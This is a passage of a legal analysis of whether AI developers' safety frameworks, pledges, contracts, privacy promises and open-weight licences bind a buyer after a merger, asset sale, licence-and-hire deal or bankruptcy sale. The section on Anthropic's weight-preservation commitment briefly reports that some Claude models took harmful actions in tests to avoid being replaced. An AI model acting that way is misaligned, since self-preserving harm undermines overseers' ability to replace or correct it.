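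In *Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999), a landslide had severely damaged an apartment complex, and its owner claimed that the engineers who had certified the site were negligent. Another company had since bought all the assets of one of the engineering firms. The court declined to extend the product-line rule to "mere negligence", so the buyer did not have to pay. Someone who claims that Larch tested its model carelessly is in much the same position as the apartment owner.

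Courts have barely begun to settle whether a design defect in a chatbot counts as a product defect. Even if it does, the family suing Larch doesn't meet the rule's first condition, because Larch still exists and has just received Corvin's money. Someone injured by the old version a year later, after Larch has dissolved, would have a claim much more like the one in Ray.

Federal labour law has its own rule. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the US Supreme Court held that a company that had bought a bottling business had to reinstate a driver the seller had unlawfully fired. The buyer had known of the labour board's reinstatement order when it bought the business. So an engineer whom Larch fired in breach of federal labour law might have a claim against Corvin that the hospital lacks.

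### The licence-and-hire deal: Character.AI and Google

Google engineers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas wanted to release a chatbot to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. In 2021 they left to found Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters. On August 2, 2024, the company announced that Google would pay $2.7 billion in a deal for a non-exclusive licence to its language model. Google rehired the two founders and hired several key employees. Microsoft had made a similar deal with Inflection earlier that year.

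The ordinary rules of succession do not make Google responsible for Character.AI's obligations after a deal like this. Google did not merge with the company or buy its shares. Its licence to the model is non-exclusive, so Character Technologies can go on using the model. Character Technologies also kept the app, the users and its obligations to them.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had killed himself that February after months of intense conversations with characters on the company's app. She alleged in her complaint that the Google deal had left behind "a shell of a company". In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed for its ruling that the facts she alleged were true, and allowed nearly all her claims to go forward, including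 two theories of Google's liability.

One theory was that Google had made a defective component. Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised chips and cloud services. The judge said it would not have been enough to allege that Character.AI used technology similar to a model Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed its own technology and took a substantial part in integrating it.

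The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted the company's wrongdoing, a claim that requires actual knowledge. Google's researchers had studied the dangers of LaMDA, the chatbot the founders had worked on, and Garcia alleged that Character.AI's model grew out of it. The judge thought this could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective. She also distinguished the cloud services Google had tailored to the start-up's needs from services open to everyone.

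Both theories rested on what Google allegedly did before the August 2024 deal, and neither treated it as the company's successor. The judge mentioned the licence only in her account of the facts. So the ruling should worry a buyer that was already the developer's supplier and investor, as Google was, much more than one whose involvement began with the deal.

Google told reporters that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out that the judge could not yet consider what either company had done to fix the problems after 2021. That evidence might have changed the result later in the case.

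By January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several brought by other families, so no court has decided whether Google was liable, or whether a licence-and-hire deal can ever make a buyer a successor. A claimant might argue that hiring the founders and most of the staff while paying for the technology amounts to a merger, but that is harder to argue when the seller still exists, owns its model and has received a large sum.

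The company that remained continued some of its safety work. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, as Giella reported in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. But it was short of money, and it filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Shazeer has since moved to OpenAI, according to Dupré (2026) in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

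### Sales out of bankruptcy

A bankruptcy sale best protects a buyer that wants a company's assets without its existing liabilities. Section 363(f) of the US Bankruptcy Code allows a bankrupt company to sell property free and clear of other people's interests in it if the sale meets one of five conditions. For example, the holder of the interest may consent, or there may be a legal way to make the holder accept money instead. The interests then usually attach to the sale proceeds, and the buyer gets a court order confirming these terms.

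Courts have interpreted "interest" broadly. Trans World Airlines had settled a sex discrimination case by promising flight attendants travel vouchers, and American Airlines bought TWA's assets out of bankruptcy in 2001. In 2003 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware ruled that American had acquired the assets free of the vouchers and of pending discrimination claims. The attendants could have enforced the settlement against TWA, so it was a much firmer commitment than anything in the Seoul text.

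A sale order does not protect the buyer from every claim. General Motors sold its business to a new company in 2009 without telling drivers about a dangerous ignition switch that some of its staff knew about. In 2016 an appeals court in New York held that the sale order could not block these drivers' claims, because they had not had a fair chance to object, and that it did not protect the new company from claims about its own conduct. A buyer of Larch's weights would likewise be responsible for whatever it did with them after the sale.

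Contracts follow a separate procedure under section 365. The bankrupt company chooses which contracts to keep and can transfer them to the buyer, often even if they forbid assignment. It must make good any defaults, and the buyer must show that it can perform them. The company can reject the rest, which leaves each customer with a claim for damages against an insolvent company. If Corvin bought Larch out of bankruptcy, it could take the profitable contracts and leave behind the one with the expensive testing clause.

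Character Technologies is now going through this process. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced a sale free and clear of all claims and interests "to the fullest extent authorized by section 363", with separate notice for parties whose contracts the company might transfer. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models. The company put the bid at over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court still has to approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, 2026.

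The announcement describes Smirks and Pangs as committed to maintaining Character.AI's "high safety and privacy standards", which is a new voluntary statement by the buyer. State attorneys general had proposed nine firmer conditions, but the standard sale contract offered to bidders contained none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the proposed sale terms, partly because the buyer would not have to follow the company's privacy policies (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). Their best chance of binding the buyer is to persuade the judge to include conditions in the order approving the sale.

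### Larch's obligations in all four deals

The table for Larch leaves out bankruptcy because Larch is solvent. It assumes that Corvin itself survives the merger, that Corvin pays a fair price in cash for the assets, and that none of the exceptions applies.

| Larch's obligation | Merger | Share purchase | Asset purchase | Licence-and-hire deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Passes to Corvin with whatever legal force it had; Corvin can amend it | Stays with Larch; Corvin's chosen directors can amend it | Stays with Larch, which no longer has the model | Stays with Larch, which may lack the staff to follow it |
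| Seoul pledge | Corvin takes Larch's place, but probably nobody can enforce it | Larch remains a signatory | Larch remains a signatory; Corvin has promised nothing | Larch remains a signatory; Corvin has promised nothing |
| Hospital contract with safety tests | Corvin owes the tests | Larch owes the tests | Larch owes them, and Corvin does too if it takes over the contract | Larch owes the tests |
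| Government testing agreement | Corvin is bound until either side gives notice | Larch is bound until either side gives notice | Larch is bound but has no new models; Corvin needs its own agreement | Larch is bound for its own models; Corvin's are outside it |
| Pending lawsuit | Corvin becomes the defendant | Larch remains the defendant | Larch remains the defendant | Larch remains the defendant; Corvin answers for its own acts |

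The first two rows matter less than they seem to, because hardly anyone could have enforced either promise against Larch. After a merger, the Seoul organisers could reasonably treat Corvin as the new signatory, and journalists might embarrass Corvin if it denied this, but the family's lawyers could not use the pledge. The exceptions to the asset purchase rule would not help them either. A court that found a de facto merger would make Corvin pay Larch's debts, but it would still have to decide whether the pledge was a debt.

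The form of the deal makes the most practical difference to the hospital contract. After an asset purchase, Larch is still bound to test new versions of a model it no longer has. If Corvin does not take over the contract, Larch will have to break it, and the hospital can claim damages. The hospital should do so promptly, while Larch still has the money from the sale. Once Larch distributes that money to its shareholders and dissolves, Delaware law continues its existence for lawsuits for only three years, and there may be little left to recover. If Corvin takes over the contract, Larch also remains responsible unless the hospital releases it.

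The testing institute has a different problem. Its agreement was never worth much as a claim for money, because either side can end it. The institute wants access to the next model, which Corvin will be training after an asset purchase. If the institute is a US government agency, a contractor generally cannot transfer a federal contract without the government's consent. The institute would therefore have to ask Corvin to sign its own agreement, which Corvin could refuse to do.

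Suppose that in a licence-and-hire deal, all the researchers who wrote the medical tests accept Corvin's offer. Larch still has to test the hospital's next version, which is due in March. Larch's remaining managers could use the licence money to hire new specialists or pay Corvin to lend back the researchers who left.

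## Can a regulator hold a buyer to the seller's public statements?

A customer who sues Corvin over one of Larch's promises has to show that Larch owed them an obligation and that it passed to Corvin. A consumer-protection regulator may not have to show either. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has warned buyers that they can violate it by ignoring the privacy promises a seller made to its customers. Privacy is the area where American law has most clearly held buyers to a seller's published promises.

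### What counts as deception

The FTC (1983) explained in a policy statement to Congress that it considers a claim, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. It presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve safety are material. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone was actually misled. It doesn't have to show an accident or a financial loss either, because it counts consumers as injured if they would have chosen differently without the deception.

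Larch's "we will pause training" is an express claim about safety, so the FTC would find it easier to begin a case than a customer suing for breach of contract. Larch would point to the clause that lets it amend the framework. But under the policy statement, accurate fine print may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. If Larch's home page says it will never release a dangerous model, and page 19 of the framework lets it change that commitment, the home page could still be deceptive.

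Vaguer statements are safer for Larch because the FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, and opinions that the speaker honestly holds. The FTC also reads a claim aimed at a particular group as a member of that group would, so it would read a technical document written for safety researchers as they would, and they would probably notice the amendment clause.

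The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order, often through a settlement, and can then seek a penalty for each breach, which it put at up to $46,517 in 2022. Private citizens cannot sue under section 5, but every state has a similar law. State attorneys general enforce these laws, often with fines for a first offence, and most states also let consumers sue.

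### Toysmart and the bankruptcy rule

Toysmart sold educational toys online and collected its customers' names, addresses and shopping preferences, along with their children's names and birthdates. From September 1999 its privacy policy said it would never share this information with third parties. In 2000 the company ran out of money and offered the customer database for sale. The FTC sued in July.

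Under the settlement the FTC announced later that month, Toysmart could sell the data only together with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related market that expressly agreed to be Toysmart's successor for the customer information. The buyer would have to follow the old privacy statement and get customers' consent before using their existing data in a new way. The promise would have bound the buyer because the FTC made accepting it a condition of the sale, not because it passed to the buyer automatically.

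Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Orson Swindle, objected to any sale because "'never' really means never". Thompson, in *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson*, defended the settlement, arguing that Toysmart had built the database by making the promise, which therefore "forms the very basis for the existence of the asset". Nobody bought the data. According to Bronski, Chen and colleagues (2001), in *FTC vs. Toysmart*, a Disney subsidiary that owned 60% of Toysmart agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the database destroyed.

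In 2005 Congress added a rule to section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code on the sale of customers' personal information. If a company has told its customers that it will not transfer this information to outsiders, and that policy is in effect on the day it files for bankruptcy, it can sell the information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it. The court can approve the sale only after a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed, and it must weigh the circumstances and find that nobody has shown the sale would break other laws.

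Companies could avoid the rule by promising less. Soon after the Toysmart settlement, Amazon added a clause saying customer information would be among the assets transferred if someone bought the company. In a later *New York Times* survey, discussed by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 85 of 99 popular websites said they might transfer users' data in a merger, bankruptcy or sale.

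### Changing the policy after collecting the data

Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme, promised not to rent out customers' information without their explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting the information to marketers anyway. That June it rewrote its policy to allow this, told none of its existing customers, and went on renting data it had collected under the old policy.

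The FTC charged Gateway with deception for breaking its original promise and for failing to give customers the notice of changes that the old policy had promised. The agency also alleged that applying the new policy retroactively was unfair, a separate violation of section 5 that does not require a false statement. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau. Gateway settled in 2004 and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The settlement also barred it from sharing the old data unless customers opted in.

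The case did not involve a sale, but the FTC later used the same argument against buyers. If a company cannot change the rules for data it already holds, it would be odd if it could do so by selling the data to someone with different rules. The privacy blog TeachPrivacy argues that a buyer's new terms would amount to a retroactive change.

### WhatsApp

Facebook agreed to buy the messaging service WhatsApp in February 2014. WhatsApp collected much less data about its users than Facebook did, and both companies said this would not change. In April, Jessica Rich, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep its promises after the acquisition, and that both could be breaking the law if it did not. She said they would need users' affirmative consent before making any material change to how they used data WhatsApp had already collected. For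 data collected in future, she only recommended giving people a chance to opt out.

In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other account details with Facebook, partly to improve Facebook's advertising. Existing users had thirty days to opt out of the advertising use, although the letter had called for an opt-in. Two privacy groups complained to the FTC within days, but the FTC brought no case over the change. The $5 billion penalty that Facebook agreed to pay in 2019 concerned other conduct.

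European regulators did more. Hamburg's data protection commissioner ordered Facebook in September 2016 to stop collecting German WhatsApp users' data. In May 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying during the merger review that it could not reliably match WhatsApp and Facebook accounts. But the fine was for misleading the Commission, not for breaking a promise to users. Pixel Envy's *Checking Up on Promises Made During Tech Company Acquisitions* quotes Cory Doctorow of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who writes that companies routinely break such promises and rarely face consequences.

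The FTC's staff turned the letter into general guidance in March 2015. According to the text in the Benton Institute's *Mergers and privacy promises*, a buyer can either handle the data as the seller promised or ask the people who were given that promise for permission to change. The staff wanted similar terms when the electronics chain RadioShack went bankrupt in 2015. The law firm ZwillGen says the staff wanted RadioShack to ask each customer for consent, or to sell the data only with other assets, to a company in much the same business that agreed to follow RadioShack's policies.

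Guidance and letters like these set out what FTC staff think the law requires. A buyer can disagree and make the agency prove its case.

### Charging the buyer of a company's assets

PlanetArt bought nearly all the assets of CafePress, a website for customised mugs and T-shirts, in September 2020. Hackers had stolen data on millions of CafePress customers the year before. The seller had told customers that its servers were secure, but it stored Social Security numbers in plain text.

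In 2022 the FTC charged both companies. Under the ordinary rule for asset purchases, PlanetArt would not have taken on the seller's liabilities. In its complaint, *In the Matter of Residual Pumpkin Entity, LLC*, the FTC stated that PlanetArt was running the website from the same building, with the same servers and many of the same staff, but did not argue that any exception to the rule applied. California judges have let buyers keep that much of a business without paying its old debts.

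The seller agreed to pay $500,000. PlanetArt paid nothing, but it had to notify the victims and improve security, and an outside assessor must check its work for 20 years. *Buyers Beware*, by the law firm Wyrick Robbins, notes that the order also covers PlanetArt's other businesses, which are unrelated to CafePress, and describes PlanetArt as an otherwise innocent purchaser.

PlanetArt settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have won. PlanetArt had also made its own promise on its checkout pages, which carried the words "Safe and Secure Shopping. Guaranteed." Likewise, if Corvin buys Larch's assets and leaves Larch's web pages running, the statements on those pages become Corvin's.

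### 23andMe

The DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 and still had about 13 million customers when a judge considered its sale that June. In every version of its privacy statement since 2007, it had told customers that someone might acquire their data with the business and that the statement would still apply. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to the officials overseeing the case that "these types of promises to consumers must be kept" and that any purchaser should expressly agree to follow 23andMe's policies, including when the purchaser later changed them (FTC, 2025).

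TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created for the purchase, won the bidding at $305 million. More than thirty states objected to the sale. The ombudsman, law professor Neil Richards, could not say for certain whether the sale was consistent with the company's promises, because he counted the assurances across its website as well as its formal policy. He wrote that the website assurances were "far more visible" than the clause about a sale, according to the news site The Record. He recommended asking every customer for consent.

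In June 2025, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale of 23andMe without holding the buyer to the company's public statements. In *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, the judge held that section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code covers only the formal privacy policy, in the version current when the company files for bankruptcy. He conceded that a company could therefore loosen its policy just before filing. But he rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive policy frees a bankrupt company from state law.

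Several states had laws requiring a customer's express consent before a testing company transferred genetic data to certain outsiders. 23andMe planned to move the data to a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. The judge found that the laws did not prohibit this because they did not regulate who could own the company that held the data. A rule about transferring an asset can therefore easily fail to cover a sale of shares in the company that owns it.

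TTAM accepted more obligations than the privacy policy contained:

- It adopted 23andMe's existing policy and promised to let customers delete their data and opt out of research permanently.
- It agreed to obey privacy laws that might have exempted it as a non-profit, and not to share personal information with insurers.
- It agreed to set up an independent privacy advisory board.
- Any later buyer of the genetic data must adopt TTAM's privacy commitments, and TTAM must report on its practices to Missouri's attorney general on request, according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections In Sale Of 23andMe* (2025).

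A federal appeals court refused to halt the 23andMe sale, which closed in July 2025, and California dropped its appeal that August (Bloomberg Law, *California Drops Appeal of 23andMe's Genetic Data Asset Sale*, 2025). The buyer, TTAM, has since renamed itself 23andMe Research Institute.

The states also had claims over a 2023 data breach, and those stayed with the seller. In July 2026 a coalition of 42 attorneys general settled them for $18 million, an amount limited by what was left in the bankruptcy estate. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison reaches multistate settlement of bankruptcy claims against 23andMe* (2026), the sale terms included many requirements that a settlement would probably have contained had 23andMe stayed solvent. The same month, the bankruptcy judge ruled that California could not seek damages from the renamed seller but could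 still ask for other remedies, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026).

### Who relied on a safety framework?

In the privacy cases, people give a company their personal data after it promises to treat the data in a certain way, and the buyer then acquires that data. If the buyer treats it differently, it harms the people the seller made the promise to, and they can't take their data back.

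Some of Larch's promises fit this pattern. If Larch told users, even in its safety framework, that it would not train its models on their conversations, and Corvin bought those conversations and trained on them, Corvin would face the same arguments as Facebook. But most of a framework is about models, and customers did not entrust a model's weights to Larch. Commissioner Thompson's argument that the promise created the asset is hard to make about weights, unless a researcher's labour or an early customer's money counts.

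Few subscribers will have read Larch's framework. That does not rule out a deception case, since the FTC does not need to find a misled customer, and few 23andMe customers can have read its privacy statement closely either. The hospital group is a more convincing example of a misled customer. Suppose it turned down a cheaper supplier because Larch promised to pause. If Larch never meant to pause, the hospital group chose its supplier based on false information, and the FTC would count that as an injury.

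California has applied consumer law to similar statements. In the 1990s Nike answered criticism of working conditions at its suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to university presidents. The California Supreme Court held in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) that false-advertising law could apply to these statements because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. Nike settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. Since 2004 private claimants in California have had to show that they lost money or property. The hospital group could probably do this by proving that it paid more for Larch's model.

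Bystanders have the most to lose if a company breaks its safety framework, but they have the weakest deception claim. If criminals use Larch's model to shut down a water company's computers, the families without water never chose Larch or saw its framework, so its statements didn't affect any choice they made. Consumer deception law protects people's choices, while much of a safety framework is meant to protect bystanders. About 1.9 million 23andMe customers deleted their accounts during the bankruptcy, but nobody can opt out of the risk that a stranger will misuse a model.

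Suppose Corvin buys Larch and emails every customer the following Monday to say that a weaker framework will take effect in a month. The old framework might have been deceptive if Larch had never intended to follow it, but Corvin's announcement doesn't mislead anyone about what will happen next.

The FTC could try the unfairness argument from *Gateway*. It would have to show a substantial injury that customers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits did not outweigh. This might work for a model that customers already depend on. If the hospital group had built Larch's model into its record system under a three-year contract, and Corvin switched off the monitoring that the old framework promised, that would look a lot like a retroactive change of terms. But a customer who can easily move to another supplier can avoid the injury. The argument is weaker still for a model Corvin hasn't trained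 yet. Such a model resembles data that a company has not yet collected, for which the WhatsApp letter only recommended an opt-out.

Corvin faces more legal risk if it keeps quiet. It would probably deceive customers if it left Larch's framework on the website but stopped following it, or if it announced that Larch's safety commitments were unchanged after telling its engineers to skip the tests. Changing the framework secretly could also be deceptive. Gateway had promised to tell customers about changes to its policy, and the FTC charged it separately for failing to do so. If Larch's framework says, as Anthropic's 2025 policy did, that the company will publish amendments before they take effect, and Corvin adopts that text, a secret amendment would be a separate deception. SB 53 also specifically bans false statements about compliance with a framework.

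An honest buyer can therefore lower Larch's standards without deceiving anyone, as long as it gives notice first.

### What regulators have said about AI companies

In January 2024 FTC staff warned companies that sell access to AI models to keep their privacy and confidentiality commitments, wherever they had made them, including in promotional material. The warning did not cover promises to limit catastrophic risks.

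Regulators have mostly pursued claims they could test. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals software that summarises patients' records and advertised a severe error rate of less than one in 100,000. That November the FTC charged Evolv, whose AI scanners check people for weapons at schools and stadiums, with overstating what the scanners could detect. Evolv's settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.

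The FTC continued to bring cases like these under the Trump administration. In April 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, though it was 53% accurate in independent tests. But in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the FTC to review earlier orders for anything that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, whose software could generate fake customer reviews. That order was about what customers might do with the product, so cancelling it did not weaken the rule against false claims by the developer.

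That month President Trump also ordered the FTC to issue a policy statement on how section 5 applies to AI models, including when the section overrides state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. In September 2025 the FTC had demanded information from seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character Technologies, about how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. The FTC made the demands as part of a study and did not accuse anyone of deception.

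The attorneys general who objected to the Character.AI sale terms in November 2026 want the buyer to make a binding agreement to follow the seller's privacy policies, as 23andMe's buyer did with their colleagues. Their strongest legal argument concerns the users' chats, which section 363(b)(1) can cover as personal information. The section does not mention safety commitments, so any conditions on how the buyer runs the chatbots would have to come from the buyer's consent, the judge's order or some other law.

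## Do promises to release, open or preserve models survive a sale?

Suppose Larch published the weights of an early, small model under an open licence, and its founder later told a conference that the company would open its strong model in the spring. Corvin buys Larch in January. Corvin must respect the licence of everyone who downloaded the small model, but it can cancel the strong model's release because the people waiting for it have no licence.

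### Weights already released

Apache 2.0 is one of the most common open licences. In the text SPDX reproduces as *Apache License 2.0* (2004), each contributor "hereby grants" a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license". "Hereby" means that the permission takes effect at once, so Larch has nothing left to do that a buyer could refuse to do.

Selling the copyright does not cancel the licence either. Under section 205(e) of the US copyright statute, set out in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*, a non-exclusive licence prevails over a later transfer of ownership if the owner granted it in a signed document before the transfer, even if nobody registered it. This protects a licence file posted online only if a court treats the file as signed, which it probably would, because American law generally recognises electronic signatures. Individual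 authors can cancel some licences after 35 years, but that right does not cover works that employees make for their employer, as a developer's models usually are.

Corvin could still take the weights off Larch's website. But Apache 2.0 lets people who already have a copy pass it on and sublicense it, as long as they include the licence, so the model would probably remain available elsewhere.

The MIT licence does not mention revocation. In *Two Kinds of “Relicensing”*, lawyer Kyle Mitchell (2023) explains that an owner can generally withdraw a licence at will, but open licences nearly always come about through contracts, and one side can't take back what it gave under a contract just because it wants to. Tracking down every copy would also be practically impossible. Another lawyer, Smith (2025), likewise wrote in *License Review Submission* that an owner cannot revoke the old terms for people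 who received the software under them.

Mitchell wonders, though, whether revocation might become more practical as people increasingly get software from a few central sites, and whether a large company might one day send a competitor a revocation notice just to cause delay.

Corvin has much more freedom over new versions. No common open licence obliges anyone to keep releasing work, and companies including MongoDB, Elastic and Redis have moved later versions of their software to more restrictive terms. The earlier versions remained available under their original terms. If Corvin improves Larch's small model, it can keep the improved weights private.

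Apache 2.0 protects users less well against patent claims. Its patent licence covers only patents that the contributors can license. If Corvin buys Larch's assets and already owns a patent on a technique the model uses, it can argue that it never contributed to the model and so never licensed that patent. A start-up that uses the model could also lose its patent licence, though not its copyright licence, if a company bought it and then brought a patent suit over the model. Apache 2.0 treats companies under common control as one licensee, and a licensee that brings such a suit loses its patent licence.

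If Larch were bankrupt, Corvin could ask the court for an order giving it the copyright free of other people's interests. Section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets licensees keep their rights to copyrights and patents when a bankrupt owner rejects the licence. That protection is less certain for a licensee who stays silent while a judge approves a sale. Most people who download a model are anonymous, so they could argue, as General Motors' drivers successfully did, that nobody gave them a fair chance to object.

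Some lawyers also doubt that copyright protects model weights, because a training process rather than a person sets the numbers. If they are right, Corvin has no copyright to enforce against people who already have the files.

### Licences that the owner can withdraw

xAI released its first model under Apache 2.0, according to the xAI's *grok-1* page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. For Grok 2 it wrote its own licence. Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) pointed out when the weights came out that the licence was revocable and limited commercial use.

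The November 4, 2025 version of xAI's licence grants users a "non-exclusive, worldwide, revocable" permission (xAI, 2025). The permission ends immediately if the user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete every copy of the model and anything derived from it. It also ends if the user joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. Users may not train other general-purpose models on it. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) notes that the licence is not a recognised open licence.

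The licence lets xAI assign the agreement, "including in connection with a merger or acquisition", so a buyer of xAI can acquire the power to withdraw the licence. A user needs xAI's written consent to assign it, so a start-up that built its product on Grok 2 and sells its assets to Corvin cannot transfer its licence without that consent.

A new owner might also tighten the terms without revoking the licence. Commercial users and their affiliates must follow xAI's acceptable use policy, a page on its website. If the owner rewrote that page, users would argue that they had agreed only to the version in place when they downloaded the model, and the licence doesn't settle the point. The licence also doesn't say how or when xAI may revoke it. A user could argue that "revocable" refers only to the listed grounds, such as a breach, but the more natural reading is that xAI can revoke the licence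 whenever it likes.

Revocation would not delete copies people had already downloaded, but a hospital or bank would probably stop using a model once its lawyers saw the notice. SpaceX does not seem to have tried revocation. In September 2026, seven months after it bought xAI, anyone could still download the weights from xAI's *Grok 2* page, which showed about 9,000 downloads in the previous month.

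### Models that a company only says it will open

A company's statement that it will open a model does not give anyone permission to use it. If the company changes its mind, a developer who was counting on the release has to rely on a claim in contract or promissory estoppel, and those claims are as difficult here as they are for safety frameworks.

A promise to a particular partner may be enforceable as a contract. If Larch signed a contract to give a university the strong model's weights by June in return for research data, and then failed to deliver them, the university could sue for breach. Whether a buyer took on the obligation would depend on the ordinary rules of succession.

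On one day in August 2026, Meta released an open model called Muse Glimmer and promised to open the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Meta pitches another reboot of its struggling AI strategy* (2026). If another company had bought Meta's models that day, it would have had to respect the licences of people who had already downloaded Glimmer, but it could have kept Spark closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate category for "Weights promised, not shipped" in its chart of leading models, and a buyer could treat the models in that category as closed.

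Elon Musk was on the other side of such a dispute when he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had betrayed its original non-profit mission and accusing its leaders of having stolen "an open source nonprofit". A federal jury found in 2026 that he had sued too late, Euronext reported. The time limit applied even to Musk, who as a founder and early donor had a much closer relationship with OpenAI than a member of the public waiting to download a model.

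### Musk's promises about Grok

When xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it said Grok 2 would soon be open, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source*. The company released the weights in August. In his announcement, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*, Musk called the model Grok 2.5 and added, "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months," which meant around February 2026.

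SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, in an all-stock deal, according to Quartz. Less than a week later, someone on X asked Musk whether Grok 3 would be open, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) said this fulfilled his August 2025 pledge to open the model, but he had only repeated the pledge. A year after the pledge, Reddit users were complaining that the model had still not appeared, according to Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*, a short summary of their discussion.

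The merger made no visible difference to the promise, although the deadline passed in the month of the sale. Musk controlled both companies and repeated the promise after the deal, and xAI had already been slow to release Grok 2. Nobody announced that the new owner had dropped the plan. The case is weak evidence of what a buyer with no attachment to the promise would do.

In July 2026, after the merger, the company published the code of its command-line coding tool under Apache 2.0. Hours earlier, it had switched off a feature that uploaded users' whole directories to its servers (Willison, 2026, *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*). The release did not include the weights of a Grok model.

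In November Musk wrote, "We aren't serving open source models." According to Goodtech's *« Nous ne proposons pas de modèles open source »* (2026), he was responding to a report about Chinese models in Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought that summer. He was not withdrawing the Grok 3 promise.

Even if Grok 3 is released, "open source" could mean much less than it did for Grok 1. Musk also called Grok 2 open source, but its licence was revocable. A buyer of Larch could likewise keep the founder's promise to "open" the strong model by publishing it on terms that let Corvin withdraw it the following year.

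### Anthropic's promise to keep old weights

A company that retires a model stops offering it to customers but can keep its weights. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025, commits the company to keeping the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on. The commitment lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company".

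Anthropic gave several reasons for preserving model weights. Some users value particular models, and researchers can learn from old ones. In tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions to avoid being replaced when they had no other recourse. Anthropic also thought, more speculatively, that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. It promised to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other labs.

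Anthropic promised only to store the weights, not to publish them or let customers use them. Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic chose to keep that model available afterwards but made no similar commitment for future models, as The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* reported.

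How long the promise lasts after a sale depends on whether Anthropic still exists as a legal person:

- **Merger.** If Anthropic merged into a buyer, it would stop existing as a separate company. Delaware law would pass its duties to the buyer, but this one would have reached its own end date on the day of the merger. If the buyer merged a shell company into Anthropic instead, Anthropic would survive and so would the promise.
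- **Share purchase.** Anthropic would continue under a new owner, and the promise would continue with it. But the owner could withdraw the promise, or dissolve the company and so bring its lifetime to an end.
- **Asset purchase.** Anthropic would still have made the promise, and the buyer would have made none. Weights are easy to copy, so Anthropic could keep an archive copy if the sale contract allowed it. Buyers usually want exclusive control, however, and a contract that made Anthropic delete its copies would make it break the promise while it still existed.

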